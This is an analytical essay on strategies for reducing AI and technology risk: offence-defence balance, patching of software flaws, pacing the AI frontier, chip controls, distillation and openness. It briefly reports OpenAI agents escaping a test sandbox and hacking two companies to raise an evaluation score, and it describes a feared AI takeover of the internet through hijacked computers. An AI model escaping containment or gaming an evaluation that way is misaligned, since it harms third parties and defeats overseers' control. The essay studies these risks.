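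Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a broader programme of protective technology in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. The name is a reply to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to go faster. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) restates the idea as two preferences. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make people better at defending themselves than at doing harm, and among those he prefers ones that spread power over ones that let a small elite decide for everybody. His models are Switzerland and the near-stateless uplands of South-East Asia, rather than the lords and castles of medieval Europe. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, attention to indoor air quality, and cryptographic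 proofs that let people show a fact about their identity without revealing the rest.

The second preference is the main difference from Bostrom's strategy, which sorts technologies by their effect on existential risk, regardless of who controls them. In a 2019 paper on his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom considered whether only very intensive surveillance and policing could protect a civilisation in which individuals can cause mass destruction. Such a system could count as protective under his principle, but Buterin would reject it because whoever ran it would hold enormous power. The two approaches also differ in emphasis, as Bostrom's principle begins with delaying dangerous technology, while d/acc is mostly about what to build.

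Decentralised defence works poorly against threats where one successful attacker is enough to cause a disaster. Giving ten thousand groups better tools for both defence and attack might make most of them safer, but it also raises the chance that one of them releases an engineered virus. So d/acc depends on finding technologies that favour the defender and spreading them without spreading the rest.

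Defences may also come too late, as Buterin seems to accept for advanced AI. ChainCatcher (2025) summarises two further proposals in his review: legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% in a "soft pause". Neither proposal speeds up defensive work, and the second would need global coordination that is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. Defences may also be hard to fund when their benefits are shared. Clean air in a railway station protects everyone who passes through, so no single passenger has much reason to buy the filter.

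Some optimists reply that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes much, citing the death rate from war, which shows no clear trend over several centuries. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure that balance. The objection is sound because deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight, and a weapon that makes attack easy might deter both sides from starting a war.

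### What happens when both sides invest more

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology, or wider access to it, helps attackers or defenders more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show that this balance can change simply because both sides invest more, although people often treat it as a fixed property of a weapon. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, then examine whether F rises or falls as both investments grow in a fixed ratio.

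In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, F first rises and then falls. At low levels of investment, the attacker uses extra resources to get through gaps in the defender's coverage. At high levels, few gaps remain. In their simplest illustration, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter wall. They suggest that France's Maginot Line failed in 1940 partly for this reason, since France didn't extend it along the Belgian border, apparently because of the cost.

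A simplified example shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of one another. The defender installs a fraction i of the repairs. The attacker can then use a given flaw with probability

p(1 − ip)

and needs only one. The table gives the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw.

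| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Defender installs every repair | Defender installs half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 99% | 9% | over 99% |

A great deal of searching for flaws makes the program safe if the defender installs every fix, but if the defender installs half or fewer, more searching by both sides never favours the defender, however good the tools become. AI mainly makes searching more effective. Whether that helps the defender therefore depends on the share of fixes installed, which has little to do with AI.

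The example assumes that the two sides find different flaws at random. When both use similar models, they will often find the same ones, which favours a defender who installs patches quickly. But attackers can also study a published patch to learn what it fixed, then attack machines that don't have it yet.

That last problem is part of a wider question about when publication helps defenders, which Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. They also ask how much effort publication would bring to finding a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily it would spread. The last three considerations often favour disclosing software flaws, because a vendor that learns of a flaw can write a patch and send it to millions of machines.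 They can weigh against publishing AI research. If a paper shows how to imitate anyone's voice from a short recording, nobody can update human hearing to detect the imitation. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that AI researchers can't simply adopt the disclosure habits of computer security. The same considerations lie behind the July 2026 dispute over whether open-weight models favour defenders.

### Software flaws in 2026

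Computer security should be one of the easier areas in which to speed up defence, because software repairs are very easy to copy. That expectation faced a large test in 2026, when the number of recorded software flaws rose sharply. Security researchers give each publicly known flaw an entry in a shared catalogue, called a CVE record. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new records by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the new records to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing their backlogs, and cautions that more recorded flaws need not mean more risk, since the flaws were already in the software.

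Attackers exploit only a small proportion of published flaws. VulnCheck puts it at about 1.4%, roughly as before, but a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public scoreboard of such data, does not calculate this share, because published records grew partly through a rule change that let more organisations file them. The absolute numbers are more informative, but they conflict. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The US government's list of exploited flaws gained 324 entries by 27 November, 45% more than the 2025 figure of 224 in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). But The Next Web reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025.

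Exploitation has probably increased, but it's less clear that AI caused the increase. The security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it followed in the third quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers also don't seem especially drawn to flaws that AI helped to find. By the middle of the year, they had used 14 of the 1,061 such flaws that VulnCheck (2026) could identify, or 1.3%, which was close to the rate for all flaws.

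Defenders do have less time. The median gap VulnCheck measured between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The gap can be much shorter for severe flaws. Rapid7 followed 43 that attackers had newly exploited, and 71% of the exploitation came within a week of disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's found exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. These companies studied different sets of flaws, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they all suggest that many machines stay exposed after a patch is available.

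### What happened to Glasswing's findings

Besides giving partners access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse this software, and small groups, often volunteers, maintain it. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it finds and what happens to them. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the May figures for reported and patched flaws, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the number of candidate flaws at that time, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

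| | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but still unpatched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while the models added almost 12,000 findings. It also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

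The 217 is too low, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two sets of figures and found that VulnCheck had counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair. That broader count was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so maintainers had repaired about 200 more flaws in two months, while VulnCheck counted 15. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement for its own products.

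Even with that correction, the broader complaint holds. Maintainers are repairing flaws faster than they were in May, but reports are arriving even faster, and the number of reported flaws still unpatched has tripled. Most of the possible flaws haven't been reported to maintainers at all. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of the possible flaws, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. The confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers will probably decline to fix. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck. The service scans projects that ask for it, and Anthropic sends unchecked reports to maintainers who want them.

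This moves the checking to people with even less time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. Of the 34 Anthropic reports that curl has published, the project judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, and it was still assessing the other nine. The models also overrate the severity of what they find. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer who trusted Claude's ratings would have trouble deciding which findings to check first.

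VulnCheck's other main criticism is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. Most of these flaws may have been of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests. But the number would also be low if private reporting had worked, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers learn of them.

Early access seems to have worked better for large companies, although their repairs don't appear in the public count. According to Anthropic's first update on the project, the security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies have paid engineers who know the code. This evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners, but APNIC describes a similar result at Mozilla, which used AI to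 help resolve hundreds of flaws in one release cycle.

### Getting a defence installed

Glasswing's money went mainly to finding flaws, which was already getting cheaper. At the launch, Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). Credits can be used to write patches as well as to find flaws, but they can't pay a maintainer's salary. By late 2026, an extra dollar spent on people who check reports and write and test repairs would probably have protected more users than an extra dollar spent on searching for flaws.

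Verifying flaws before reporting them also helps. KIberblick runs its own small search programme, which verifies each finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick has an interest in claiming a high fix rate, and its careful method may not scale to 38,000 findings. Still, the comparison suggests that maintainers are more likely to act on a few reliable reports than on many doubtful ones.

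A patch that the maintainer has released may not yet be installed on any machine, and Anthropic says that the patches in its own count aren't necessarily widely installed. Automatic updates solve much of this problem for phones and browsers, but hospitals and factories often have to test a patch first and may have to stop work to install it. Governments can set deadlines for patching. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to judge a patch's urgency by whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it would give the attacker. In the most urgent cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw.

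A defence doesn't protect anyone until somebody installs it. A funder assessing a defensive project should ask who will install the result, how long that will take, and who is paying them. The time needed for installation affects when to start, as Sandberg's example of quantum-safe encryption shows. Engineers are already building codes that should withstand powerful quantum computers, which don't exist yet. But an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so a bank that waits to switch until such a computer arrives can't protect the messages that were already recorded.

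### Why biology is slower

In biology, too, the gap between finding a defence and using it can last for years. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Trials and manufacturing took until December, which was very fast for a vaccine. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, but the last natural case of the disease was in 1977.

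AI could shorten the design stage, but Moderna's took only days. It can do less to shorten the months a trial needs to show whether people stay healthy, or the time it takes to build a factory, refrigerate the doses and persuade people to accept them. An attacker doesn't need most of these steps, since a contagious pathogen copies itself and spreads on its own. If AI speeds up biological design equally for both sides, the attacker probably gains more in the short run. Publishing a dangerous method to help defenders is also much riskier in biology than in software, because the defenders may need years to use it.

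The biological defences most worth speeding up are therefore ones that people can put in place before they know what the threat is. Sandberg recommends vaccines that work against a whole class of pathogens and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop some attackers from getting their materials. Air filters and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including new ones, without a new trial for each. Offices and schools could fit the filters during ordinary renovations, years before an outbreak.

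## Slowing dangerous capability

When a defence takes years to put in place, delaying the danger it guards against can also gain time. Delaying the dangerous capability by a year adds as much to the safety margin as finishing the safety research a year sooner, provided the research continues at full speed. Developers can hold back on their own or agree on a common pace. Governments can require tests or licences before release, restrict chip sales, or act against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

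### When delay lowers total risk

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it grows over time. For example, a large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth in any given year, but the chance adds up over thousands of years. A step risk comes from a transition that people go through once, such as building the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risks, but it can reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

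*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* by Stephen McAleese quantifies this comparison, taking most of its numbers from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Danger | Type | Estimated chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Natural events such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes | State | 1 in 10,000 |
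| Natural pandemics | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | Step | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | Step | 1 in 10 |

The state risks add up to about 0.3% per century, or 0.003% per year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

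The other step risks weaken the case for delay, because an aligned superintelligence might have helped people get through them safely. Together they come to about 8% per century, so if they are spread evenly, each year of delay adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk, a twelfth of what it removes. But the amount of risk that each further year removes shrinks over time. If it halves every ten years, a further year of delay starts to do more harm than good after about 36 years, or sooner if other technologies become dangerous faster than Ord expected.

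McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. However, the proposals of 2026 involve delays of months or a few years, and for these the conclusion holds despite large errors in his estimates. Even if the yearly reduction in AI risk were a fifth of his guess, it would still be more than twice the risk added. The conclusion does depend on safety research continuing during the delay. The calculation also leaves out the ordinary harm of waiting, such as people dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

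### The speed-limit model

People learn some of a technology's dangers only by building it, and others only as time passes, so nobody knows in advance how fast it can safely be developed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how a regulator should act in this situation.

In their model, one firm chooses in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology. The firm can raise this level or hold it steady, but never lower it. The technology is either good, so that society gains more at higher levels, or bad, so that society loses more, and nobody knows at the start which it is. Both raising the level and waiting produce information. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.

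The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is. If society's payoff is v, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. This covers both a firm that escapes part of the harm and one that captures an outsized share of the gains.

Suppose a firm's product has a 60% chance of being good, which would benefit society by 10 each year, and a 40% chance of being bad, which would harm society by 10 each year. The firm receives the whole benefit but bears only half of the harm. Everyone will learn whether the product is good or bad after one year, and it affects society for two years.

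| Expected payoff over two years | Launch now | Wait a year, then launch only if it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 | 6 |
| Firm | 2 × (6 − 2) = 8 | 6 |

Society does better if the firm waits, but the firm does better by launching now.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum level for each date and revises it as information arrives. The firm pays nothing up to that maximum and may not exceed it. The regulator finds the right maximum by working out what path she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

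They prove that no other system of taxes or caps guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm learns and however willing it is to take risks. The regulator can't guarantee more than she would achieve through direct control, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. A firm that always goes up to the limit gives her that same result. A firm stays below the limit because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Society is more cautious than the firm, so it gains from that restraint too, and the regulator therefore needs to set a maximum speed but no minimum.

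A second theorem shows that, for technologies with a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace. This is useful because a firm that expects the regulator to back down may change its behaviour to influence the next rule.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to cases where people can make a bad technology good over time, for instance through safety research. They assume that such repair is no easier at higher levels, and often harder. An adaptive limit is still the best rule, but the regulator has to account for the chance of repair when she calculates it.

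The model is a good argument for a cap that moves with the evidence, but it includes only one firm and one regulator, so no competitor can overtake a firm that obeys, and no second country can refuse to take part. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be, who should set it, and how to monitor and enforce it. A real regulator would have to measure the "level" of AI, perhaps by computing power or test scores, and developers would have a reason to make progress in ways that the measure doesn't capture.

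### Restraint by a single developer

A developer can slow down without waiting for a law or an agreement, as OpenAI briefly did in 2026. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the incident forced the company to pause model training.

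A pause by a single developer delays the frontier by no more than that developer's lead. If the leading developer is three months ahead and pauses for six, its closest competitor reaches the next capability only three months later than the leader would have. If the developer in second place pauses, the frontier may not slow at all, though the leader might feel less pressure to hurry. Competitors can also win customers and hire staff from the developer that paused.

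Holding back a product may also gain little time, as Christiano's estimate of a few weeks for ChatGPT suggests.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Because restraint by one company achieves little, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement published on 28 July 2026, they warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They said that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, while competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical tools and forms of governance.

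The AI workers who signed an open letter were asking for the ability to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 1,324 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

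In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to slow the improvement of their models now. His first reason is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second is the OpenAI incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

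His plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult for competitors, so governments would have to help.
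- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei would let companies keep training models but wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and wants evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in the pause others proposed in 2023, because models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study. Christiano similarly thinks most useful safety research will happen close to the time when AI becomes dangerous. If they are right, a month of delay is more useful now than it was in 2023.

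Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some other large AI companies joined the call within two days. Policymakers were more divided, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. The White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These measures make a future limit easier to monitor, but they don't slow anyone down. Amodei writes in the same essay that everything is now happening faster.

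He therefore proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Amodei's support for strong state laws and legal liability, but criticises Anthropic's strategy of trying to stay near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that the strategy partly works for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz concludes that racing for the lead isn't worth it, particularly because he considers Anthropic's safety standards inadequate. A common speed limit would also suit a company already near the front,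 which is a reason to have outsiders set the limit, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

### Tests and licences before release

A government can require developers to test a model or obtain a licence before they release it, though the US arrangement for government access before release is voluntary. A requirement like this delays public access and gives defenders some time to prepare. It does much less to slow frontier development, because the developer can keep using the model internally. If the model is already helping to build its successor, a month's wait before release may hardly delay the successor. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly address this problem, since they would see what happens during training.

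A government can stop a closed model quickly, even after its release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order was effective but crude, because it also cut off Americans. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

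### Limits on chips

The specialised chips used for frontier training are easier to control than code or ideas. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, attributes democracies' lead in computing power to these controls and to American and allied innovation.

Chinese executives have described a shortage of computing power. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in 2025 called limited chips and computing resources the most severe problem. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, said that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Liang also estimated that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to achieve the same results.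 If a developer's computing power grows fourfold each year, that handicap delays it by six months to a year.

AI technology gets past the controls through smuggling and legal loopholes. In testimony on a US Senate committee's website, Feith (2026) argued that recent news of both suggested that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had got through. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten the controls.

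Chip limits have less effect on people who use open-weight models, because these users skip training, the step that needs the most chips at once. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate, because running a model on a large scale still requires them. Chip controls can therefore restrict a government that needs a data centre to run ten thousand copies around the clock much more than a criminal who may need only one copy.

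### Distillation

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it a very large number of prompts, stores the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities at much lower cost. Preventing distillation slows the developers who are catching up, not the one in the lead. That can still help with safety, because a developer that is further ahead can pause for longer without being overtaken.

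In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation is common, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

Many American companies defend distillation itself. Microsoft organised an open letter, dated 24 July and signed by 235 companies, that called the technique widely used and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. Nvidia and Amazon signed, and OpenAI signed later. Willison notes that Anthropic did not. Three days after the letter, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while saying that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The companies may agree about the technique but disagree about who may use it, on whose models and at what scale.

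It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The executives' complaints about chips suggest that distillation explains only part of their companies' progress, since a company that could make most of its progress by copying answers should care less about computing power. But those complaints date from 2024 and 2025, and distillation may have become more important since. An American developer could get better evidence by cutting off the suspected accounts and then measuring whether its Chinese competitors fell further behind.

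A developer can't easily stop competitors from training models on its model's answers, because it sells those answers to millions of customers and has to work out which customers are doing this. A competitor can spread its prompts over many accounts. And if a strong model has open weights, anyone can generate its answers on their own machines, where the developer can't see them.

### Whether work moves to less careful developers

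The most common objection to slowing down is that only careful developers will do it. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, predicted that if one nation slowed its AI research, others would speed up to gain an economic advantage. Amodei has argued that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much the followers copy. Suppose that half of a follower's progress comes from imitation, and that the leader's next model arrives a year late. As a rough estimate, the follower is delayed by six months, so it catches up by only six months.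 If it does all its own research, it catches up by the full year. So the more that distillation explains China's progress, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

Narrowing the gap between rivals might not always increase the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are very hostile, a capable laggard may cut corners on safety to win, and catching up then lowers the shared risk. But catching up raises the risk if the rivals are less hostile or the laggard is far behind.

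Governments could also negotiate. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the United States to begin discussing pacing with China at the two countries' September dialogue, though it did not expect a treaty to result. IFP, another think tank, wants the two countries to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. An agreement would be the most complete answer to the objection, but it is also the furthest from ready. Until one is in place, the leader can slow down only as far as its lead allows.

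### Whether progress jumps afterwards

Another objection is that slowing AI development could create what McAleese calls a hardware overhang, an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for running AI. If a government freezes the size of training runs for three years while the computing power available to developers doubles each year, they can jump to training with eight times as much when the freeze ends, and safety researchers get no chance to study the models in between. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build a superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford a safety team.

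The jump happens largely because the freeze ends all at once. A regulator could instead raise the permitted size in steps and pause for tests after each one, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive limit allows. Developers might also buy fewer chips if they expected the limit to last, which would leave less unused hardware when it ended.

The spread to smaller organisations is harder to deal with. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress as well, though he expects chip manufacturers to resist this. His alternative is to give only trustworthy organisations access to large amounts of computing power, which is more practical while most chips are in large data centres. He also considers having the large laboratories buy enough hardware to stay well ahead of everyone else, but that could bring the danger forward and use up the time the delay was meant to gain.

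### Goertzel and Pitt's case against bans

Goertzel and Pitt think that a failed ban on general AI could be far riskier than no ban. Countries that respected it would stop development while "rogue nations" continued, so the first general AI might arrive somewhat later but come from people less concerned with ethics. They expect such a ban to fail because violations would be harder to detect than nuclear tests, and because nobody could draw a clear legal line between general AI and ordinary useful software.

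They were developing an open-source general AI system, so they had a stake in the question, but their historical argument deserves a serious answer. They found few cases in which speculative long-term risks led advanced economies to slow a technology that was loosely defined, obviously profitable and already used in many industries. Their main exception was nuclear power. They argued that governments slowed it because it brought modest economic benefit, was confined to one sector, was clearly defined and posed immediate risks.

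AI still fails two of the tests, because its benefits are more than modest and extend beyond a single sector. But the risks are more immediate than they were in 2012, since AI agents have now broken into real companies. It is also easier to define what to restrict, because a regulator can limit very large training runs without deciding which programs count as general AI. Such runs need data centres that are hard to hide, so violations should be easier to detect than Goertzel and Pitt expected. These changes make a limit on the largest developers more realistic, but they don't make a worldwide ban on AI research enforceable.

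Goertzel and Pitt also recommended developing general AI sooner. Their reason, which Betz records, was that with an early start the tools would be weaker and progress slower, so work on ethics would have time to keep up. This argument made some sense in 2012, when few people were working on general AI and their tools were weak. It gives little reason to hurry now that developers have enormous data centres and AI systems that help with the research. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with a lot of human involvement, which is close to what Amodei now wants the law to require.

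The warning about reckless developers will become more relevant if training gets cheaper. A limit on large data centres works only while dangerous systems need them. Once a small team can train such a system on hardware that inspectors would overlook, the limit will mainly restrain developers who choose to obey it.

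## How openness changes a race between developers

Openness tends to shorten leads, so a leading developer has less time to pause before a rival overtakes it. This is the basis of the central argument in Bostrom's 2017 paper. He mostly used "openness" to mean prompt publication of algorithms, ideas and source code, so his argument concerns shared methods more than downloadable models.

One developer gets ahead of another through better algorithms, more computing power or more data. If all developers share their algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them are close to the front. Bostrom worried most about the last stage of the race, shortly before somebody builds superintelligence.

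Suppose that developers can build part of the control mechanism only after the rest of the system works. In Bostrom's example, that part takes six months to design, build and test. A developer with a ten-month lead can do this work and still be four months ahead. If the lead is two months, a rival gets its own system working four months before the leader finishes, and may skip the controls entirely. Having more competitors makes this worse, because they are more likely to include a reckless team and less likely to agree to wait. If each rival near the front independently has a 10% chance of being willing to skip the control work, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten.

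A narrow lead also rules out safety methods that make a system less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept the slowdown until researchers found a control method that slowed the AI less, or until the world agreed to prevent anyone from building the unsafe version. In a close race, the developer would lose to the first rival that skipped the safety method.

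The argument is weaker for work published long before the last stage, because most of those ideas would have spread by then anyway. Bostrom therefore thought a project might reasonably start open and become closed later.

Openness also affects how fast the whole field moves, though Bostrom gave this less weight. When one developer shares more than it has to, research probably speeds up. A law or custom that made every developer share could slow research, because companies would earn less from each new idea and might spend less on looking for more.

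### Who gains power when methods are open

Closed development is also risky because one company or a small group could keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but adds that the value of avoiding one depends partly on whose preferences would have prevailed under it.

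It's harder to predict who would gain influence instead. If progress is limited mainly by computing power, sharing algorithms favors whoever can buy the most chips, namely existing governments and large companies. If all that's missing is one last clever idea, openness helps small groups. A group working in secret has to make every discovery itself, so a group twice as large is more than twice as likely to win. When research is shared, the winner only has to add the final idea, and Bostrom expects the chance of winning to grow roughly in proportion to a group's size.

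In 2017 he couldn't say which input would be scarce. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that computing power is now the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. If so, sharing methods mostly strengthens organisations that already have money and data centres, which is very different from what Musk described.

Open weights give smaller users limited independence from developers. A hospital or foreign government with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer raises prices or withdraws the model. Customers who lost access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 had no such protection. But being able to run a model doesn't give anyone the means to train the next one, so open weights spread the use of AI much more widely than they spread control over its development.

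Bostrom also worries about the spread of power, because every additional group with a cheap and very destructive technology raises the chance that somebody uses it. He uses the term "singleton" for a world with one coordinated decision-making body at the top, whether that is a dictatorship or an effective global agreement. Openness makes both kinds less likely, so a person could oppose rule by a small group and still want few developers to have advanced AI.

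Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. He also notes that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

Openness could also reduce the pressure to race. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if a rival wins have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But they have to believe that the sharing will continue, and a developer that can stop releasing its models openly can't offer much assurance. In July 2024, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI the path forward. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next model closed and "eventually" offer open versions.

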